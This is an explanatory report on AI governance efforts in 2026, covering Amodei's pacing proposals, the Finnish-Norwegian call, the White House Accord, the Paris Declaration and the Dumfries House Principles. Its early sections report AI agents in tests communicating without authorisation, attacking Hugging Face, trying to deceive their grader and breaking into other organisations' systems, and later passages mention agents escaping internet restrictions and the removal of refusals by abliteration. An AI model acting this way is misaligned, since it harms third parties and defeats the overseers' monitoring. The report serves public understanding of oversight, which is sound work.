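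More than 800 people had signed at the launch, and more than 100,000 have signed since. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, along with people who rarely agree on politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

The statement does not say who would decide that its conditions had been met. The institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. Such a survey could measure public support in one country, but scientific consensus is harder to establish while leading researchers disagree about whether the danger is real. It is also unclear when the ban would start to apply, because companies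 are approaching superintelligence by steadily improving general-purpose models, without a separate project that a government could shut down.

### The break-ins of 2026

The later calls rest largely on events of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised way to communicate. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and looked for ways to deceive the program that graded them. Some ran experiments that hurt their own chances but helped the group. Hugging Face was the victim, although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They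 Started* calls this a joint project between the two companies. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Nobody was hurt and the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, but governments and executives now had real cases to cite.

### From a staff letter to Amodei's plan

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to a summary by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, they wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better ones. The employees asked for the means to slow this research when necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

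Two months later, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that he had seen from the Hugging Face attack what a badly behaved group of agents would attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

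He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling such behaviour. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these problems, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

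Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in that order, and he set no date for the second or third.

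In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believed careful developers could build it safely.

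In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Mowshowitz mainly objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the market so that competitors copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a race to the top. He argues that Anthropic's lead also pushes competitors to build superintelligence sooner, and that even the best safety practices in the industry are far from adequate. Amodei concedes the first point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

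### The call by Finland, Norway and their partners

Politicians reacted quickly to these warnings. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. He began contacting other leaders. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays interviews by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes.

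On 21 September 2026 Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the result. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
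- UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders set no deadline and left the thresholds to later negotiations.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the text at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's Finnish-language release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The others included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

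Reports differ on whether France signed. France was not on the Finnish president's list at the launch, and two days later Hindustan Times still listed it among the countries that had not signed, along with the United States, China and Britain. The call remained open to other leaders. Either way, President Macron supported the main idea. 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект* reports that at around the same time he called for an international AI organisation to keep the best models from ending up in the hands of a few.

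UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the day it appeared. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* also reports that five days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and deepening inequality.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, which France had asked to take up AI and security. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that rival countries had cooperated before on powerful new technologies. Amodei suggested an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system of evaluations to monitor progress around the world. The ban he suggested is much narrower than the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, and governments could base it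 on an existing treaty that outlaws biological weapons.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was also about human control. In December 2026, Bill Gates, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, sent the US Congress a letter with seven points.

### What each proposal would need to verify

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, governments would have to know that nobody was secretly training it. The most practical way to check is to monitor the hardware. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and check records of how operators used them. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance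 in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's largest run two years from now with an eighth of the computation. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit on computation and monitor a growing number of data centres.

To coordinate a slowdown, developers would need to measure the speed of progress. One candidate measure is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, which the UN's scientific panel found was doubling every four to seven months. If agents can do one-hour tasks today and the length doubles every four months, they will do eight-hour tasks in a year. At half that pace, they will do tasks of just under three hours, so Amodei is right that slower progress would "still seem fast".

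*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a more limited scheme that does not depend on measuring speed. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They analyse the danger, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet agreed safety conditions. Outsiders would have to check that the tests were honest and that work had stopped. They would need to see models that companies use only internally, because a developer could delay a public release while still using the unreleased model to improve its successor.

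Competition law is another obstacle, since competitors who agree to limit their output may be forming an illegal cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

Embedded evaluators are meant to do much of this checking. They would compare a company's safety promises with what its staff do, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. For example, an evaluator might find that engineers had switched off a required monitoring tool to meet a deadline, something outsiders could not learn from a published report.

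Amodei cites the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Their record shows that access is not enough. Carmen Segarra, who supervised Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. She released the recordings in 2014, after the Fed dismissed her, and the Fed rejected her account. Bank supervisors also have legal powers, whereas an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

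Someone would have to test the most capable models and report the results for a UN institution to know when one had crossed a threshold. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them quickly. An AI agency could more easily inspect data centres, approve evaluators and collect their findings. Even then, under the text the leaders signed, crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting of states.

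Some critics think this route is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told the news agency AWP that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He argued, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He said they could already use European AI law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Some of this could start at once, but those laws apply only where a government has jurisdiction, so they could not stop a developer in a country that chose not to enforce them.

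### The case against slowing down, and the replies

The US government opposed the plans for international control. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. The next day Michael Kratsios repeated the objection to global governance that he had made in New Delhi, and said that rapid progress was no reason to stop development. Støre said he had heard Trump say that only beating China mattered.

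Jensen Huang of Nvidia has opposed restrictions for years. In June 2025 he said that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that developers make a technology safer by working in the open. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race, partly because Western countries were too cynical and had too many rules. He later softened this, saying that China was only just behind and that America should race ahead. A limit on training could cost Nvidia a great deal in chip sales.

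Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September 2026 that the industry did not need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had itself delayed a model over safety and security concerns, the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat reported. Leaving such decisions to each company works if every company is willing to hold back when it should, but it does not help when a company sees a competitor about to overtake it, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve.

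The argument about China has force because America's lead is short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If American companies took an extra year to reach a dangerous level of capability and Chinese companies did not slow down, the Chinese companies would probably reach it first.

Amodei accepts this premise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against copying a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of export controls, and that this gives them the means to stay ahead. In effect, Amodei wants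 to widen the lead and use part of it for safety. Huang draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China, because he thinks export controls push the country to develop its own chips.

China is unlikely to accept limits on its AI from a country that is trying to keep it behind. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, argues that risks as large as those Amodei describes need rules that reach beyond a group of democracies. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, using arms control methods that worked between countries that did not trust each other. The Institute for Progress suggests a smaller start, in which the United States uses its existing talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. The Trump administration objects to global governance, but in September 2026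 it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Slowing down would also delay any benefits of AI, whatever China does. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would prevent five million deaths a year. Counting only lives, a one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than one in 1,600. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent will easily accept that trade, while someone who thinks it is close to zero will not. Much of the disagreement about a slowdown comes from this difference in estimates.

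Amodei's plan also faces a commercial objection, because a rule that slowed every company equally would help the leaders keep their positions. He writes that a coordinated strategy would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the plan. This commercial interest is a good reason to let legislators and independent experts set the limits, but the Hugging Face attack remains a problem regardless of who benefits from the response.

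### What companies and governments did

Companies took up the proposal for embedded evaluators fastest. Anthropic committed to admitting them when Amodei published his September essay, and in November he wrote that the company had begun working with them. Altman promised soon after the first essay that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access. Amodei's progress report covers only Anthropic, so it does not show whether OpenAI has kept that promise. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. The White House Accord later that month recommended similar checks across the industry.

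The best-documented pauses in training followed security failures. On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. These decisions came before Amodei's essay and the leaders' call. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an OpenAI agent that had got past internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to OpenAI agents that had probed US government websites.

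A later training delay at Anthropic may be different. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed the delay in the second part of his essay, where he also described voluntary steps towards his proposed rules. Even if the delay was one of those steps, Amodei was acting on his own argument rather than changing the company's plans in response to an outside call.

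To meet its deadline, the campaign for red lines had planned for governments to endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and for the UN dialogue in Geneva to list clear and verifiable ones in July. By the end of the year, it wanted either states to begin a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing ministers to open talks on a treaty. The New Delhi Declaration contains no red lines, and the delegates in Geneva agreed to no new duties.

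By early December 2026 governments had not reached the enforceable international agreement that the signatories wanted. The Finnish and Norwegian call came closest to the alternative, a joint statement by willing states, but its supporters agreed only to explore an institution and did not prohibit anything. In November several AI companies signed a text in Paris that promised shutdown mechanisms, which resembles one of the red-lines campaign's examples. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, which helps to run the campaign, said the text lacked teeth. When the campaign launched, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* doubted that the United States and China would slow down to enact such rules. In 2024, almost a year before the campaign began, the two countries had agreed that humans, and not AI, should control decisions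 to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is the nearest thing to a red line between them, but it is a political statement without inspections.

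## The accords and principles of autumn 2026

Between 29 September and 4 December 2026, AI companies signed two texts and helped write a third. Six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, and nine companies and nine governments signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. Participants from six companies worked on the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented. None of the texts carries a penalty, but they differ in what developers are expected to do and in who could check whether they have done it.

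### The White House Accord

The accord is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and Trump published it on his own social network, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed as heads of their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Sam Altman.

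The Free Press Journal quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" at the centre of the text:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment. The accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to watch. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
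2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording on hacking was a response to that summer's break-ins. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models went beyond their intended limits.

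Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. Financial auditors, however, work to accounting standards that the company doesn't write. Under the accord, the company decides what its controls should do, and the outside auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended". For example, if a developer's software raises an alarm whenever an AI agent contacts more than ten outside computers in a minute, an auditor can confirm that the alarm works, but the third layer doesn't require the auditor to ask whether an agent that stays within that limit could still break into a hospital's computer systems.

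The other layers depend on people inside the company having real power. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that executives had called for faster testing. An internal team under the second layer would face the same pressure. The board committee has limited power at Meta because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

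Most of the accord only states what the signatories believe companies should do, but one sentence near the end is closer to a promise. In it, the signatories call the controls and audits critical to a safe future and say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. They also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

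Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he argued it is very hard for someone to "get into these models" because they are so complex. This is an odd defence of the accord, because its third layer has an outside auditor do something similar. Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually sues companies for breaking public promises, because it can treat a false promise as a deceptive practice.

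Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought it was the wrong kind of start. He told the broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded from the other side of the debate on regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

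Lawsuits may supply some of the pressure that the accord lacks. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against computer intrusion and argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a case can produce damages only after something has gone wrong, and nobody had grounds to bring this one until the break-in at Hugging Face.

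### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord contains no dates and places no duties on the government. The administration left the details to an AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton that the country lacked "a coordinated national strategy" against cyberattacks that use AI. They asked the government for quicker deployment of defensive AI tools and for security standards for autonomous agents.

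On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, members of the task force met the six companies and settled some milestones. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, represented Musk's side. CNA quotes the White House's account of what was agreed, in which the verbs vary from one milestone to the next:

| Date | Milestone | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Companies "agreed" |
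| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Signatories "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee meets to review compliance | Each company "will aim to" |

None of these milestones was due yet when the King presented his principles the next day. The first two gave the companies four weeks, which is enough time to appoint a team or sign a contract with an auditor. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has an auditor if it publishes the name. It is less clear what the auditor will do at first, because the minimum standards are due a month after the auditor arrives. For the December milestone on controls, companies need only announce a process, which they could do in a press release.

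Reports differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding deadlines", citing Semafor, but also writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. No law enforces them, so "binding" can mean little more than that the companies agreed to them in front of officials. Even so, the meeting made the accord more precise by adding dates to what in September was an undated belief, open to criticism as vague. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask six companies to name their auditors.

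### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris at which governments and companies signed a joint declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Agents from another of these companies had attacked Hugging Face in July.

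The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated on the evening of the meeting, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It includes a tenth company, Tokyo's Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list of 10 November. It also names four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio for his research organisation LawZero and Henry Papadatos for SaferAI, and says the text is open to new endorsements. The Dutch version has one more subject on which the signatories want quick results, "verification", meaning ways to check that others are keeping their promises, but neither version explains how to do this.

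The absences matter more than the discrepancies. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia or any Chinese developer. Finland, Norway and Canada backed both the Paris text and September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, but Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa backed only the Call. Several of the companies that signed in Paris work far from the frontier, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Britain's signature is a small change of course. It rejected an earlier Paris text in February 2025, partly because that text contained too little on national security, and the new one covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

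The signatories made three commitments: to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control; to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format; and to create a public repository for those findings. This is needed because companies now describe their tests so differently that readers can hardly compare them. But the signatories did not name anyone to run the repository or say when it should open.

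In the second commitment, on responsibility, all signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is the strongest promise in any text of that autumn, but what it requires depends on the country. Companies in France or the Netherlands have the EU's AI Act to comply with, but the promise requires nothing of companies in countries where the authorities have set no standards for frontier models.

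Developers of frontier models take on further duties to disclose what their models can do, where the models fail and what risks they know of, and to build mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". Covering training and internal use is valuable because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. The shutdown duty is unavoidably limited to models within a developer's control, since nobody can switch off a model that strangers have already downloaded. For downloaded models, developers only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

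The third commitment, to share information and warn one another of incidents, has the weakest wording of the three. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The governments make a firmer commitment on whistleblowers, and anyone can check in a year's time whether Sierra Leone or Canada has met it. They commit to offering secure and confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks, on reasonable grounds, without fear of retaliation.

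The declaration names the texts it builds on, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control. It describes AI as an "unprecedented" source of economic progress but does not mention jobs or sharing the gains. Campaigners at CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth, and it does lack deadlines, penalties and a monitoring body. But it commits both companies and governments to the same text, which the White House Accord does only in that Trump also signed it.

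### The Dumfries House meeting and the drafting

King Charles invited about 60 people, mostly from technology companies, to Dumfries House in Ayrshire in September 2026, shortly after Amodei had called for slower development. Those invited included Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Tino Cuellar, Anthropic's head of global affairs. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), the King warned of "existential dangers" if AI technologies fell into the wrong hands and asked whether people did not need sufficient means of control before it was too late.

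Huang opposed a coordinated pause and argued that each company is responsible for releasing its products safely. The White House Accord opens with almost the same idea, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". But a few days after the Scottish meeting, Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that laboratories should be closed down if they could not make their models safe. A company acting alone is unlikely to close itself, so someone else would have to make that decision.

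The King has no regulatory power, but he can bring people together. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey's AI institute told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WSOC-TV, that this worked partly because of Buckingham Palace's prestige and partly because Britain is not competing with the United States and China to lead in AI. The subject also suits the King's long-standing interest in the environment and in what he calls harmony, the view that people are part of nature.

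After September, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on relations between Britain, Europe and the United States, arranged confidential talks among the participants and then published the result. The King said he had heard of "robust debate" and occasional disagreement, but the public does not know who disagreed or about what.

### The ten principles

The principles, in the order that Infobae gives, are:

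1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve human beings and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
5. Humans must remain responsible when the stakes are ultimate.
6. These principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. The benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly.
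9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. It can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

Three of the ten principles are about economic and social matters, a much larger share than in the accord or the declaration. They are no more specific than the Asilomar principles of nine years earlier on shared benefit and prosperity. The word "burdens" is a useful addition because it could cover the electricity and water that data centres use as well as lost jobs, but the principle does not assign the burdens to anyone.

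One passage beneath the headings reads, "Technical power confers no right to govern." The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes another, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court would recognise these terms, because much of negligence law depends on which harms a defendant could have foreseen. But developers often cannot predict what a new AI model will do, so a company might call a harm unforeseeable even though it knew in general that its models behaved in unexpected ways. Developers are also expected to address "potential existential risks", a phrase that appears in neither the accord nor the declaration.

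Under the fifth principle, decisions to kill someone, convict them, or deny them care or liberty must stay with humans. These must be real decisions rather than ceremonial approvals, a distinction that phrases such as "human oversight" do not make. If software proposes 100 targets in an hour and an officer approves each one, the officer has 36 seconds per target. A human has formally made every decision, but probably could not question any of them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a computer system had flagged for refusal; Cigna disputed the account. Both practices would violate the principle, but anyone applying it would still have to decide how much time and information a real decision requires.

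The drafters were more cautious about red lines. They wrote that limits in three areas (biological weapons, AI that replicates itself autonomously, and attacks on critical systems) should require international agreement. They also wrote that anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account. The text supports red lines without setting any, so the companies that took part have not promised to refrain from anything in the meantime, though they could have done so without waiting for governments. The three areas overlap heavily with those of the campaign for red lines described earlier.

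### Whether the companies signed

News reports describe the companies' role in three ways. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories" and cites the BBC. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), whose title uses the newspapers' nickname for the text, likewise says that companies "put their names to" it. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* says they agreed to the principles. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that the guidelines were developed with them.

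The evidence suggests that the companies helped to draft the principles and support them, but did not sign them. Freedom Bunker reports that no company formally signed, and that the BBC, the source LaCasse relies on, described them as agreeing. The site is minor and reposts other outlets' stories, but *Machina Carta*, from the Cypriot newspaper Politis, independently states that the text has no legal force because there is no signed document. Royal sources told the Press Association that the companies showed voluntary support by helping to write the principles and attending the reception. The sources would probably not have cited attendance if the companies had signed.

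Attendance at the palace reception is weak evidence of agreement with all ten principles. Huang, who had been in Scotland, did not attend. Anthropic sent its regional policy head, Liam Booth-Smith, and OpenAI sent George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs its work with governments. The best-known person there from an AI laboratory was Hassabis, who had stopped running Google's AI work in August and become DeepMind's chairman. Nobody at the reception could have changed a company's release policy that afternoon, whereas most of the signatories in Washington were chief executives.

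| Company | White House Accord | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Helped draft |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Helped draft |
| Google | Signed | Absent | Helped draft |
| Nvidia | Signed | Absent | Helped draft |
| Meta | Signed | Absent | Not among those named |
| xAI | Signed | Absent | Not among those named |
| Microsoft | Absent | Signed | Helped draft |
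| Amazon | Absent | Absent | Helped draft |

Google and Nvidia signed a text with an American president and helped with a royal one, but they did not join the only text in which companies accept oversight by national authorities. Their reasons are not public. Amazon has not signed any of these texts.

### How people received the principles

Those closest to the project responded most warmly. Hassabis said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to the values people want to live by, and Osborne said that safety should set the pace of progress. Taken literally, Osborne's remark would commit OpenAI to holding back any model whose safety work was unfinished, whereas the principles call only for prudence. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called the principles timely and mentioned AI agents that had escaped their bounds.

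John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but described what it lacked. In remarks printed by IT-Online, he said engineers would have to make clear who is accountable at every stage from design to decommissioning, test and monitor systems as they change, and be able to step in when something goes wrong.

Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles but criticised governments. He argued that recent cyberattacks, and warnings that AI might soon defeat the encryption protecting data on the internet, showed that companies could not go on deciding alone what happens. He told the BBC that companies were warning of existential risks from their own products while governments offered them tax cuts and data centres, and that it was time for the authorities to listen. Hassabis praised the principles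 for looking beyond regulation, but this leaves regulation to others, and Russell doubts that anyone is doing it.

Governments disagreed on how urgent the matter was. The day before the reception, the White House said after meeting the companies that the recent discoveries about encryption did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". At the palace, the King told guests that responsible use of AI had become an "even more acute" issue since September and that there was "little time to lose".

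### One model under all three texts

OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all three texts, so all three would cover a model from either company. Suppose one of them trains a model that can break into well-defended networks. For three months its engineers use the model only internally, to write code for its successor, and then the company wants to sell the model. Who may test or audit it, and on what terms?

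Under the White House Accord, the company chooses and hires an external auditor to assess whether its controls are working as intended. The audit covers the three internal months because the controls apply during training as well as deployment. The auditor examines the controls but need not test the model. The four layers provide for reports to the board committee, not to the government or the public.

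In Paris the developer committed to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", which means testing the model itself. But it promised this support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The developer could argue that its existing agreement with a government institute is enough, or that an evaluator it has never worked with falls outside its arrangements, though it could hardly argue that a model that breaks into networks carries too little risk. It should publish the findings in a standard format unless they are sensitive, and the most important finding, how the model breaks in, certainly would be.

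Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports that the Dumfries House Principles call for "rigorous testing before deployment". A company could say that its own testing was rigorous and that three months of internal use did not count as deployment. The principles include no reporting requirement, so nobody could disprove either claim.

Suppose, finally, that the auditor finds engineers had switched off a monitoring tool for two weeks. The board committee should make sure they switch it back on. Under the Paris text, the company recognises the value of sharing information about serious incidents, but it has not promised to report this one. None of the texts obliges it to delay the sale. If the lapse had led to a critical safety incident, an existing California law, SB 53, would require the company to tell the state within 15 days, which is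 more than any of the new texts would require.

| | White House Accord | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of developers | Four layers of controls and audits | Disclose risks, support independent evaluation, be able to shut models down | Test before deployment, keep humans responsible for the gravest decisions |
| Deadlines | None in the text; 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 added later | None | None |
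| Outside checks | Auditor or evaluator whom the company hires | Independent evaluators "as appropriate"; national authorities | None |
| Who learns the results | Board committee | The public, for non-sensitive findings | Nobody in particular |
| Penalties | None | None | None |
| Economic risks | Omitted | Omitted | Fair sharing, work and education |

### Burnham's plan for Manchester

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to turn this agreement in principle into one between governments. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and might escape human control. He intends to use Britain's presidency of the G20, which begins in January 2027, to negotiate a global agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact, which leaders would ratify at their summit in Manchester that November. He planned to outline his ideas to other leaders at the G20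 meeting in Florida in December.

Its central demand is that humans remain in control of the technology. "We are drawing that line in the sand today," Burnham told the committee. A surge in cyberattacks in the preceding weeks had given him a recent example of what he meant. Every statement described so far in this section would support human control in some form, so the negotiations will be about what a government must do if humans lose control of a company's model.

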